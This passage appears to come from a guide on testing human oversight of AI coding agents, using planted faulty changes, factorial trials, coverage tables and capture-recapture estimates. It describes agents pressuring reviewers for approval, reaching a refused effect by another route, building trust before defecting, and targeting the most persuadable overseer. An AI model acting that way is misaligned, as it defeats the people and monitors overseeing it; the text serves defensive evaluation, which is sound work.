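3. A question remains that only real staff can answer, such as whether months of good work by the agent have made reviewers less careful.

If the professionals approve a third of the planted changes in the copy, the operators already have good reason to fix the process, and deceiving their own staff would add little.

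A test with real staff can then be small, with only a few items planted among the ordinary work of consenting staff and the mildest attack that answers the remaining question. Some of the items should be ones that professionals have already reviewed, so the evaluators can compare the two groups. If the results are similar, professionals can probably stand in for staff when the next version of the model is tested. If staff miss many more faults, the copy probably lacks something important, perhaps the long queue or the agent's good record, and the evaluators should add it before they rely on professionals again.

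## Measuring people and technical safeguards in one design

A reviewer who approves a faulty change after the agent has asked her three times may have given in to pressure, or she may never have noticed the fault. To tell which, evaluators have to vary the pressure on her and the technical difficulty of the change separately, and then combine them.

### A trial with four arms

The smallest design that does this has four arms, which are sets of planted items that reviewers see under different conditions. For the folder fault in the internal reporting tool, the arms could look like this:

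| | The agent asks once | The agent presses for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The screen lists what the automated check did not cover | Neither | Social pressure only |
| The screen shows a plain green mark | Technical difficulty only | Both |

The technical difficulty in this trial is a green mark that could lead the reviewer to assume too much. In another trial, it could be a fault that spans several files or a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Evaluators should change only one of these difficulties per trial so they know which change affected the result. They should also define the pressure in advance, for example as up to two further requests after a refusal, within the limits participants have agreed to.

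Each reviewer should see items from all four arms in random order, so that a careless reviewer raises all four rates instead of making one arm look worse. The evaluators also need several comparable faults, and should rotate them so that each one appears equally often in each arm. If the hardest faults all end up in the pressure arm, the results will overstate the effect of pressure.

Evaluators mix the planted items in with ordinary work, and the agent needs to press for approval of some harmless changes too. If it presses only for faulty ones, reviewers can learn to refuse whatever it presses for and score well without finding any faults.

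### What to count

The main outcome is wrongful approval, in which the overseer approves an item she should have refused. Evaluators should count it per item rather than per message, because pressure works partly by giving her several chances to approve the same item. If she passes the item to a colleague, it counts as caught only if the colleague refuses it.

An agent may also reach the same result another way after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests. The agent then carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. So at the end of each run, the evaluators should check whether the unsafe effect happened, which in the folder example is open access. If the reviewer refused but the agent caused the effect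 another way, the safeguards as a whole failed even though she did her job.

Evaluations also need to count wrongful refusals, since a reviewer who refuses everything never approves a fault. Airport baggage screening has the same problem. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, because a bag may be harmless or not and the screener may stop it or let it through. Suppose a reviewer sees 2,000 changes, 20 of them planted. If she refuses one harmless change in ten, she holds up 198 of them. Her employer probably won't accept that for long, even if she does well on the planted items.

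Finally, the evaluators should time each decision from when the reviewer opens the item. Timing it from when the agent submitted the item would mostly measure how long the item waited in the queue.

### Whether two attacks reinforce each other

Here are some invented results, with 100 decisions in each arm:

| Arm | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Technical difficulty only | 6% |
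| Social pressure only | 8% |
| Both | 24% |

Technical difficulty alone adds 4 percentage points to the baseline of 2%, and pressure alone adds 6. If the effects were additive, the arm with both would have a rate of 2 + 4 + 6 = 12%. The actual rate is 24%, which is 12 points higher. With 100 independent decisions per arm, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 1 to 23 points.

The same results show no excess when compared as ratios. Technical difficulty multiplies the baseline by 3 and pressure multiplies it by 4, so together they should multiply it by 12, which gives exactly the observed 24%. The claim that the attacks reinforce each other therefore holds only if effects normally add rather than multiply.

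In epidemiology, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. A report that two attacks "interact" therefore means little unless it names the scale. *Annual Research Review* points out, in a discussion of developmental disorders, that even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale. For example, if the arm with both attacks had come out at 18%, that would be 6 points above the additive prediction and 6 points below the multiplicative one.

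Operators should usually look at the additive scale, because they have to deal with the number of bad changes that go live. In the invented example, adding the separate results gives an expected 12 wrongful approvals per 100 such requests, but the actual number is 24. *Annual Research Review* likewise describes the additive scale as the accepted choice for public health. It prefers the multiplicative scale where the theory involves successive stages. A researcher might have such a theory here, for example that the green mark stops some reviewers from looking and that pressure then mainly affects those reviewers. But the rates alone don't establish this, because neither scale points to a particular mechanism, according to the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. It is safest to publish all four rates, so that readers can do both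 calculations.

An exact match with the multiplicative prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the "neither" arm contains only two wrongful approvals. The data are compatible with a combined rate from about a fifth of the prediction to nearly six times the prediction.

*Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* notes that studies need much larger samples to detect an interaction than to detect the effect of a single factor. In the invented trial, pressure raises wrongful approvals by 6 points without the technical difficulty and by 18 points with it, an average of 12. The interval around that average runs from about 6 to 18, half as wide as the interval around the excess, which is the difference between the two effects. To measure the excess as precisely as the average, the evaluators would need 400 decisions per arm.

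### When the monitor and the reviewer miss the same item

A joint failure occurs when the technical safeguard and the overseer miss the same item. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of unsafe items and a reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of unsafe items get past both. But the same items may be difficult for both. The table shows what happens to 1,000 unsafe items if the reviewer misses 60% of the items the monitor missed.

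| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items the monitor misses | 100 | 100 |
| Items the reviewer misses | 200 | 200 |
| Items both miss | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

Separate tests would give the same scores in both columns, but three times as many items get past both safeguards when the misses overlap. The separate scores show only that the joint miss rate is between 0 and 10%.

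A monitor and a reviewer are likely to miss some of the same items because some items are hard for anyone to spot. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, offers a rough analogy. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses are almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, but that people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. In some conditions of *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target on both viewings 12.8% of the time, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. A monitor and a reviewer may differ more than two viewings by one person do, so their misses could overlap less.

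Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate a joint failure rate. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask users to approve its commands one at a time. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. An automated classifier judged the same commands.

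| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands and the testers refused 13.6%. The testers approved 95% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 85% of those it caught, so the misses overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap made little difference because the testers approved most commands anyway. About 100 commands would have got past both if the misses had been independent, and 110 did.

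A person may still add something to a classifier. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and they didn't see the classifier's verdicts. Seeing them could have made the testers more careful or less. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how much harmless work either safeguard would have blocked.

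Joint failures are rare, so measuring them directly takes many items. In the invented example, sending 100 unsafe items through the monitor and reviewer would produce about two joint failures if their misses are independent and about six if they overlap, and a count of four would fit either case. It is more efficient to give the reviewer items that the monitor is already known to miss. She would miss about 10 of 50 such items if the misses are independent and about 30 if they overlap, a difference that is easy to detect. Multiplying her miss rate on these items by the monitor's overall miss rate gives the joint miss rate, provided that the 50 items are typical of what the monitor misses.

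### What a clean record proves

If the reviewers refuse all 60 planted items, the upper limit on their true rate of wrongful approval is roughly 5% at 95% confidence. At a 5% rate, they would have a 4.6% chance of a clean record (0.95⁶⁰), and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. When there are no wrongful approvals, dividing 3 by the number of decisions gives approximately this upper limit.

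This calculation treats the 60 decisions as independent, but if six reviewers make ten decisions each, the exercise has sampled only six people's habits. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 60 decisions are then equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%.

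Sixty identical results don't show how much the reviewers differ, so the evaluators have to take the correlation from earlier exercises or assume a value. In the most extreme case, each reviewer either always catches the fault or always misses it, which leaves only six independent results and a limit of about 39%.

If the six reviewers are the whole team, the 5% limit is fair for their average, assuming the items are independent. The higher limits apply if the result is also meant to cover similar reviewers, including people who join later. Decisions also cluster by item. If six reviewers all see the same ten faults, they make 60 decisions, but the exercise tests only ten faults.

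A low failure rate per person can also be misleading in a large organisation. If each of 50 overseers has a 2% chance of approving an unsafe request, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That figure applies if the agent can choose whom to ask and needs only one approval. If it needs two particular people to approve, the chance is 0.04%, again assuming independence. Overseers who share the same training and screen are likely to fail together, so 64% is probably too high and 0.04% too low.

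Even bringing the upper limit down to 2% would take about 150 independent refusals by the reviewers, with no wrongful approvals.

### Why people miss rare faults

The results also depend on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are planted or unsafe. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

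*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes later studies that found the same effect with road hazards and medical images. Professional training does not remove the effect, since Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because rarity makes them more reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Sensitivity didn't change reliably when targets became rare, but the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing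 there". The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts. A reviewer who does well in a quiz full of faults may therefore have the necessary skill but still miss the same faults at work, where faults are rarer.

People may miss some targets because they answer too fast, even though they noticed them. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that miss rates rose from 10% to 31% as targets became rarer, but that the rise largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Later experiments with realistic luggage images didn't confirm that corrections remove the effect. A short period in which reviewers can withdraw an approval is still worth trying in an exercise, because it is easy to add and the log will show whether anyone uses it.

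Attention also drifts when nothing happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A half-hour session may be too short for mind wandering to show.

None of these laboratory tasks involved reading code or judging an AI agent's explanation, so their miss rates don't carry over to AI oversight. The direction of the effect probably does, so improving the monitor may make the reviewer worse by making unsafe changes rarer. For example, if 1% of an agent's changes are unsafe and the monitor removes nine in ten of those, only about 0.1% of the changes that reach the reviewer are unsafe.

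### How too many planted items flatter the overseer

Breast-cancer screening offers the clearest warning for evaluators. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, raising the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The researchers kept the inserted cases out of official reports, and told radiologists that a case was inserted only when they tried to file an abnormal finding for it.

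The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Besides the difference in prevalence, the readers in the session knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because they would expect people to try harder when the patients seem real. But the exact cause hardly matters to an evaluator choosing between a quick session with many faults and a longer period with few, because the quick session would have produced less than half the clinic's miss rate.

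A test crowded with faults may also overstate how often reviewers wrongly refuse. The radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in the clinic. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction expected from a criterion shift. Such a test may therefore make reviewers look both more vigilant and more obstructive than they are.

Realistic prevalence requires many reviews, though. The invented four-arm trial needs 400 decisions on planted items, which at 1% prevalence means 40,000 reviews, for example 2,000 each by 20 reviewers. Real staff would have done nearly all of these reviews anyway, but recruited professionals who spend ten minutes on each would need more than 6,600 paid hours. Evaluators who use stand-ins will therefore almost always plant items at an unrealistically high rate. They should state the prevalence next to every miss rate and treat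 the result as probably too favourable. If they have the budget, they can also show some reviewers the same items at a much lower prevalence to estimate how much it changes the miss rate for this task, since the ratio from breast screening may not apply.

The variety of planted faults also matters, because people miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner mixed several kinds of target, people missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees a planted permission fault every week may stay alert only to permission faults.

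*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that airports use to insert X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. The software, which many countries require, is meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure them, but the inserted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make it less effective. Planted code changes can also look unrealistic, for example if they all come from one account or arrive at the same hour. Evaluators could check for this before the exercise by asking a few people who won't take part to sort planted changes from real ones.

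It is less certain whether planting improves detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect of rarity. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

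An exercise also shouldn't give overseers feedback after each decision, because few of them get an immediate answer in their real job. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When faults are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

### How often people approve what agents ask

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. If 99% of the prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they review plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

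The experiment with the 1,053 testers is better evidence, because every tester faced a command they should have refused. Each tester made only one such decision, so the results are not clustered by person. The 13.6% figure is accurate to about 2 points either way for people and commands like those in the study. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been quicker to click from the start.

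Many users remove themselves as overseers. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files, and some reports involved both. Reported cases can't show how often approval fails, but they do show that evaluators should first check whether the overseer sees the requests at all.

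Code review is slower and more deliberate than clicking through prompts, but it shows a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. (Many reviews end in a comment rather than a decision, so these rates are not comparable with the 97%.) Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone.

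Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, as their developers intended, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues rather than slower reading.

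Planted items can settle what these observational data leave open, because evaluators know how bad the items are and can keep that constant from month to month. They can also separate several explanations for a high rate of wrongful approval:

| Explanation | What the results should show |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Reviewers miss more of the same faults when fewer items contain one |
| Automation bias | They miss more with the green mark than without it, even when fresh |
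| Fatigue | They miss more late in a session, with or without the mark |
| Social pressure | They approve more faults after repeated requests than after one |
| Trust earned by a good record | They look less closely at an agent that has been reliable, and more closely again after it makes a visible mistake |

Several of these can be true at once. In the invented trial, the green mark alone raised wrongful approvals from 2% to 6%. That increase would measure automation bias when the agent isn't pressuring the reviewer. For the same reason, the log should include the time of day, the number of items already reviewed and the length of the queue.

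An agent working against its reviewer could earn her trust with good work and choose when to stop. Evaluators should therefore place some of the planted items after a long run of sound changes.

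## Finding and interpreting coverage gaps

A miss rate applies only to the conditions in which evaluators measured it. If every planted change reached reviewers through the approval screen on an ordinary weekday, evaluators don't know how reviewers would handle the same change if it arrived in a chat message while two colleagues were off sick. A coverage gap is a combination of role, channel and circumstance that evaluators never tested, or that they tested and found to have no working safeguard.

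### Building the coverage table

To see what they haven't tested, evaluators first need a list of everything they could test. For the company with the coding agent, the list could use four factors:

- **Role:** approver, auditor, alert handler, or the person who grants exceptions.
- **Channel:** approval screen, chat, tickets, code comments, or alert queue.
- **Workload:** light, normal or heavy, each with an agreed number of waiting items.
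- **Staffing:** full or short.

That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. The evaluators should cross out only the ones that can't occur. Auditors may have no reason to use the alert queue, but if the agent can reach them there, the combination stays on the list.

At a prevalence of 1%, even one planted item per combination would mean 12,000 reviews. Software testers face the same problem when a program has many settings, and they often use pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. The number of tests can't be smaller than the product of the two largest factors, as Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, point out for their own design. Here the minimum is 5 × 4 = 20, because each test can pair only one role with one channel. The following 20 tests are enough:

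| Channel | Approver | Auditor | Alert handler | Exception granter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | Light, full | Normal, full | Heavy, short | Light, short |
| Chat | Normal, short | Heavy, short | Light, full | Normal, full |
| Tickets | Heavy, full | Light, full | Normal, short | Heavy, short |
| Code comments | Light, short | Normal, short | Heavy, full | Light, full |
| Alert queue | Normal, full | Heavy, full | Light, short | Normal, short |

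Each cell represents one test and lists its workload and staffing level. Together, the tests cover all 71 pairs of values, such as an auditor with a heavy workload or chat with short staffing.

NIST explains that the number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors but quickly with the number of values per factor. Adding a fifth factor with four values, such as the kind of fault, would leave the minimum at 20 tests, while adding a sixth channel would raise it to 24.

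Evaluators should write the number of decisions next to each result, since one refusal in a cell proves little. Putting an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate takes 60 independent refusals per cell, or 1,200 decisions for the whole table, which is more than most exercises can collect. In a first exercise, it usually makes more sense to spread the items thinly across the cells, because one failure is enough to reveal a gap, and to add items later where a decision depends on a precise failure rate.

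### What pairwise testing can miss

The tests in the table give the approver a heavy workload only when staffing is full, so they miss the combination of heavy workload and short staffing, which may well be when she approves things too quickly. The 20 tests cover every pair of values but only 80 of the 154 combinations of three values. Four more tests would cover every combination of role, workload and staffing. Covering all 154 would take at least 60 tests in total.

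How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that 67% of the failures in one NASA application needed only a single value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. Across the applications they studied, no failure needed more than four to six values. They warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing four-way to six-way combinations for very strong assurance, though even that doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

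These figures come from software, and none of the six studies that Kuhn lists for the finding in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* is about people. Kuhn also calls the data "certainly not conclusive". Combination testing assumes that most failures involve few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes, but a tired reviewer may approve a bad change because five or six things each made her slightly less careful. She may also reject an item one day and approve the same item on another, so one successful test of a combination is weaker evidence than it usually would be for a program.

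Wan and Wang tested AI models that answer questions about images. They altered the image and the question separately, then together in 400 combinations. Two Qwen models each gave a wrong answer under at least one combination for 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 separate alterations, although fewer than 0.6% of the answers to combined alterations were wrong. Pairwise sets of 25 tests found 53–57% of the affected questions. Testing the most severe combinations first found 65–68%, and ordering combinations by other models' past failures found about 80%.

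That is only an analogy for human oversight, but it supports using failures from earlier exercises to choose tests beyond the pairwise set. It is also a reason to test more than the busiest, worst-staffed day, since 11–14% of the questions that passed under the 25 most severe combinations still failed under others.

Some gaps can't appear in a table like this. A tutorial on the method (SBA Research, 2019) lists timing and the way testers group values among the remaining problems. If "heavy" means anything over 30 waiting items, a test with 35 doesn't show what happens with 200. The order of events can also matter, since a reviewer may judge the agent's explanation differently if they see a warning before it rather than after.

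### Four results for each combination

"Pass" and "fail" are too few labels for the cells. Evaluators should record one of four results for each combination:

- **Not tested.** No overseer made a valid decision. This includes runs that the directors stopped early.
- **Tested and held.** The overseers refused the planted items and passed on the problem as the process requires.
- **Tested and failed.** At least one planted item got through.
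- **Noticed but not escalated.** Nothing got through, but an overseer saw the problem and told nobody who could act on it.

The last result is not a success, even though the reviewer refused the change, because the agent can resubmit it to a colleague who doesn't know about the first attempt.

Suppose 13 of the 20 tests passed, four ended in wrongful approvals, and in three someone noticed the problem but didn't escalate it. A report of "65% passed" would leave out the 100 combinations that nobody tested, and would treat wrongful approvals and failures to escalate as the same problem.

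### Following one planted item

When the planted change to folder permissions reaches the reviewer, she has to notice that it opens the folder to the whole company, and refuse it. She then reports the problem by recording it where her colleagues can see it. Someone has to escalate the report to a person with the authority to restrict the agent. That person contains the problem, for example by suspending the agent's control over permissions and checking whether it has made similar changes elsewhere.

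Here are invented results for two teams:

| Stage | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items received | 40 | 40 |
| Noticed | 14 | 38 |
| Refused | 13 | 37 |
| Reported | 13 | 36 |
| Escalated | 12 | 13 |
| Contained | 12 | 12 |

Both teams contained 30% of the items. Team A overlooked most of the faults but dealt with nearly all of those it noticed. Team B noticed almost everything but escalated only 13 of its 36 reports. If the evaluators had scored refusals instead of containment, team B would have scored more than 90%. Training in spotting faults would do little for team B, and a clearer escalation route would do little for team A.

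Evaluators should calculate the rate for each stage from the items that reached it. They also need the overseer's reason for each refusal. If she refused a change over a missing test without noticing the permissions, the item counts as refused but not noticed.

Evaluators should record a time as well as a count for each stage, because a fast response can follow a slow detection, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

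Later stages get fewer trials because items drop out at earlier ones. Team A's results are very weak evidence of how it would cope with 40 reports in a month. To test this, evaluators can give some finished reports directly to the people responsible for escalation and containment. They should count these trials separately, since nobody on the team had to find the fault.

### Estimating the weaknesses nobody found

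The coverage table contains only the combinations people thought to include. Capture-recapture can estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, using the overlap between the findings of two teams that search independently. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a later catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12 weaknesses, or half. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, or 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses, so an estimated four remain unfound.

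With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the count of shared weaknesses. If there were five instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still unfound, and if there were seven, the total would be about 17, with two unfound. The result could shift by this much depending only on whether "approvers don't check permissions" and "approvers trust the green mark" are counted as the same weakness. Someone outside both teams who hasn't seen the calculation should make that decision.

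Briand, El Emam and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the simple formula in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. The set of weaknesses mustn't change between searches, so nobody should fix anything until both teams have finished. All the weaknesses must also be equally easy to find, which is rarely true. If some are obvious, both teams find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

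Teams with similar habits make this worse. Suppose the 20 weaknesses all concern written requests, and 15 more arise at shift handovers, which neither team thought to examine. The two lists and the estimate would not change, although the true total would be 35. According to *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, testers tend to focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and rewards for easily identified harms can strengthen this tendency.

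Two runs of the same attacking model aren't two independent teams either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that the model with the most consistent success never reused stolen credentials on another service in that study, so it could miss whole routes however often it ran. The estimate can instead come out too high if the teams agree that one will take chat and the other tickets, because their overlap then shrinks for reasons unrelated to how much is left to find.

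### How the method has performed in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand and colleagues tested it on requirements documents with a known number of defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates were generally too low. No version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5–16%.

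El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors reviewing documents with 30 defects. They recommend Chapman's corrected formula, which gives about 19 instead of 20 for the two teams above and still produces an estimate when two teams find nothing in common. With two average inspectors, its median estimate was 3% too low when all the defects were easy to find and 33% too low when a third were hard to find.

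A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors have found 20 of the 30 defects in a document, and the organisation wants them to find at least 57%. If the total is estimated at 24, they appear to have found 83% instead of the true 67%, but both figures meet the target. If the target were 70%, the same estimate would wrongly pass the document.

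Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also trace underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't meet. But Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) concluded in their review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, that the field still needed experience from practical use.

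The main lesson for a combined exercise is to record findings by tester as well as by team. Five testers who search alone before comparing notes allow a better estimate of how many weaknesses remain than two teams with one list each. Evaluators could also plant some known weaknesses and measure what share the testers find. But Briand and colleagues cite an objection from earlier work that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would again make the estimate too low. Evaluators should treat either estimate as a likely minimum. If it is four, they have good reason to keep looking, and they shouldn't stop just because it is zero.

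### Gaps between teams

Some weaknesses lie in how two parts of an organisation work together, even when each part works properly on its own. Testing the parts separately is likely to miss these weaknesses, because each test supplies whatever the other part was supposed to provide.

The clearest example of a coverage gap is an alert that no team owns. Separate tests miss it because the monitor passes if it sends the alert, and the alert handlers pass if they respond well to an alert they are given. In daily work, the alert may go to a queue that the security team and the engineers each believe the other is watching. Evaluators can find this gap in a combined exercise by following each alert until a named person opens it.

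Another gap comes from exceptions granted outside the formal process. A manager may widen the agent's access in a chat message because the formal process takes two days. Tests of that process can't detect the change, and the person who normally grants exceptions never sees the request. At the end of an exercise, the evaluators should compare what the agent can actually access with its officially recorded permissions.

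Reviewers may also rely on the same evidence as the monitor. If both judge a change mainly by the agent's summary, a misleading summary can cause both to fail. The log of the reviewer's screen will show whether she opened anything the monitor hadn't used.

Identity checks can also be missed when two teams each assume the other does them. The approval system records who clicked "approve" but doesn't verify who made the request, because the team that runs it expects the approver to know. The approver assumes that the system has already confirmed the requester. Each team can pass a test of its own duties as it understands them, so evaluators should ask both teams, for the same request, what they checked and what they thought the other had checked.

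Reviewing responsibilities on paper could find some of these gaps with less effort than testing, so it is worth doing first. But the review relies on people's accounts of who does what, and a gap may exist because those accounts are wrong.

### What a short exercise can't cover

An exercise lasting a few weeks can't reproduce influence built over months. Even if reviewers already have habits from working with the agent, they formed those habits in ordinary work, so their decisions don't show what would happen if an agent had spent half a year gradually getting them used to larger requests.

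The exercise may also leave out the most susceptible person. Suppose one of 50 overseers is much easier to persuade than the others. If the evaluators test ten people at random, they have an 80% chance of missing that person. The chance is higher if people who expect to do badly are more likely to decline to take part. An agent with access to all 50 may need to persuade only that one. Testing everyone would help, but a careful reviewer may be much easier to pressure during a bad month.

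Evaluators also can't test against a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can run the same attack with several existing models of increasing capability. If wrongful approvals rise from 5% with an older model to 15% with a newer one, 15% clearly isn't an upper limit. A flat rate is mildly encouraging, but the next model may find an approach that none of the others tried.

Evaluators should list these three limits beside the coverage table and mark them as not tested. The limits don't belong in a cell, and readers could otherwise assume that a table with every cell filled covers everything.

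### Less uncertainty or false reassurance

The best argument for these tests is that operators have to make decisions anyway, and without a test they are guessing. A failure is firm evidence that a route exists. Refusals also rule out some possibilities, at least under the tested conditions. Even a rough estimate can be better than none. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, the Chapman formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice.

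The argument against them is that people may read too much into a good result. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when a red team has limited access or resources. It also cites research questioning whether red-teaming is reliable and reproducible, since the choice of testers, their instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the results. Managers who see 20 successful tests may remember the number and forget the 100 blanks. Staff may also become most careful in the situations they know the evaluators test.

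Which argument is stronger depends largely on what the operators would have done without the exercise. If they would have let the agent's changes go live after one approval anyway, almost any honest test is an improvement. If they would have kept a second approver, a clean result from 20 of the 120 combinations could lead them to remove her, and the exercise would have made the system less safe. Before they relax a safeguard because of the table's results, they should check that someone has tested the combinations in which they would then depend on the first approver alone.

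## Repairing, retesting and reporting

When reviewers in an exercise approve changes they should refuse, the operators can train them to notice bad requests or change the process so that one wrong approval does little harm. Training is the more familiar option, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of employees, though with phishing emails rather than AI agents.

### Two large trials of phishing training

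UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent its staff a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 employees. The hospital had randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link went straight to a training page. The page was either general or about that email, and either plain text or interactive questions. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

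On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least effective one and 30.8% on the most effective. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had finished it recently did no better than those who had finished it long before.

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because completing the plain-text version brought no such benefit. However, fewer people completed the interactive version, so those who did may have been more careful than those who completed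 the plain-text one.

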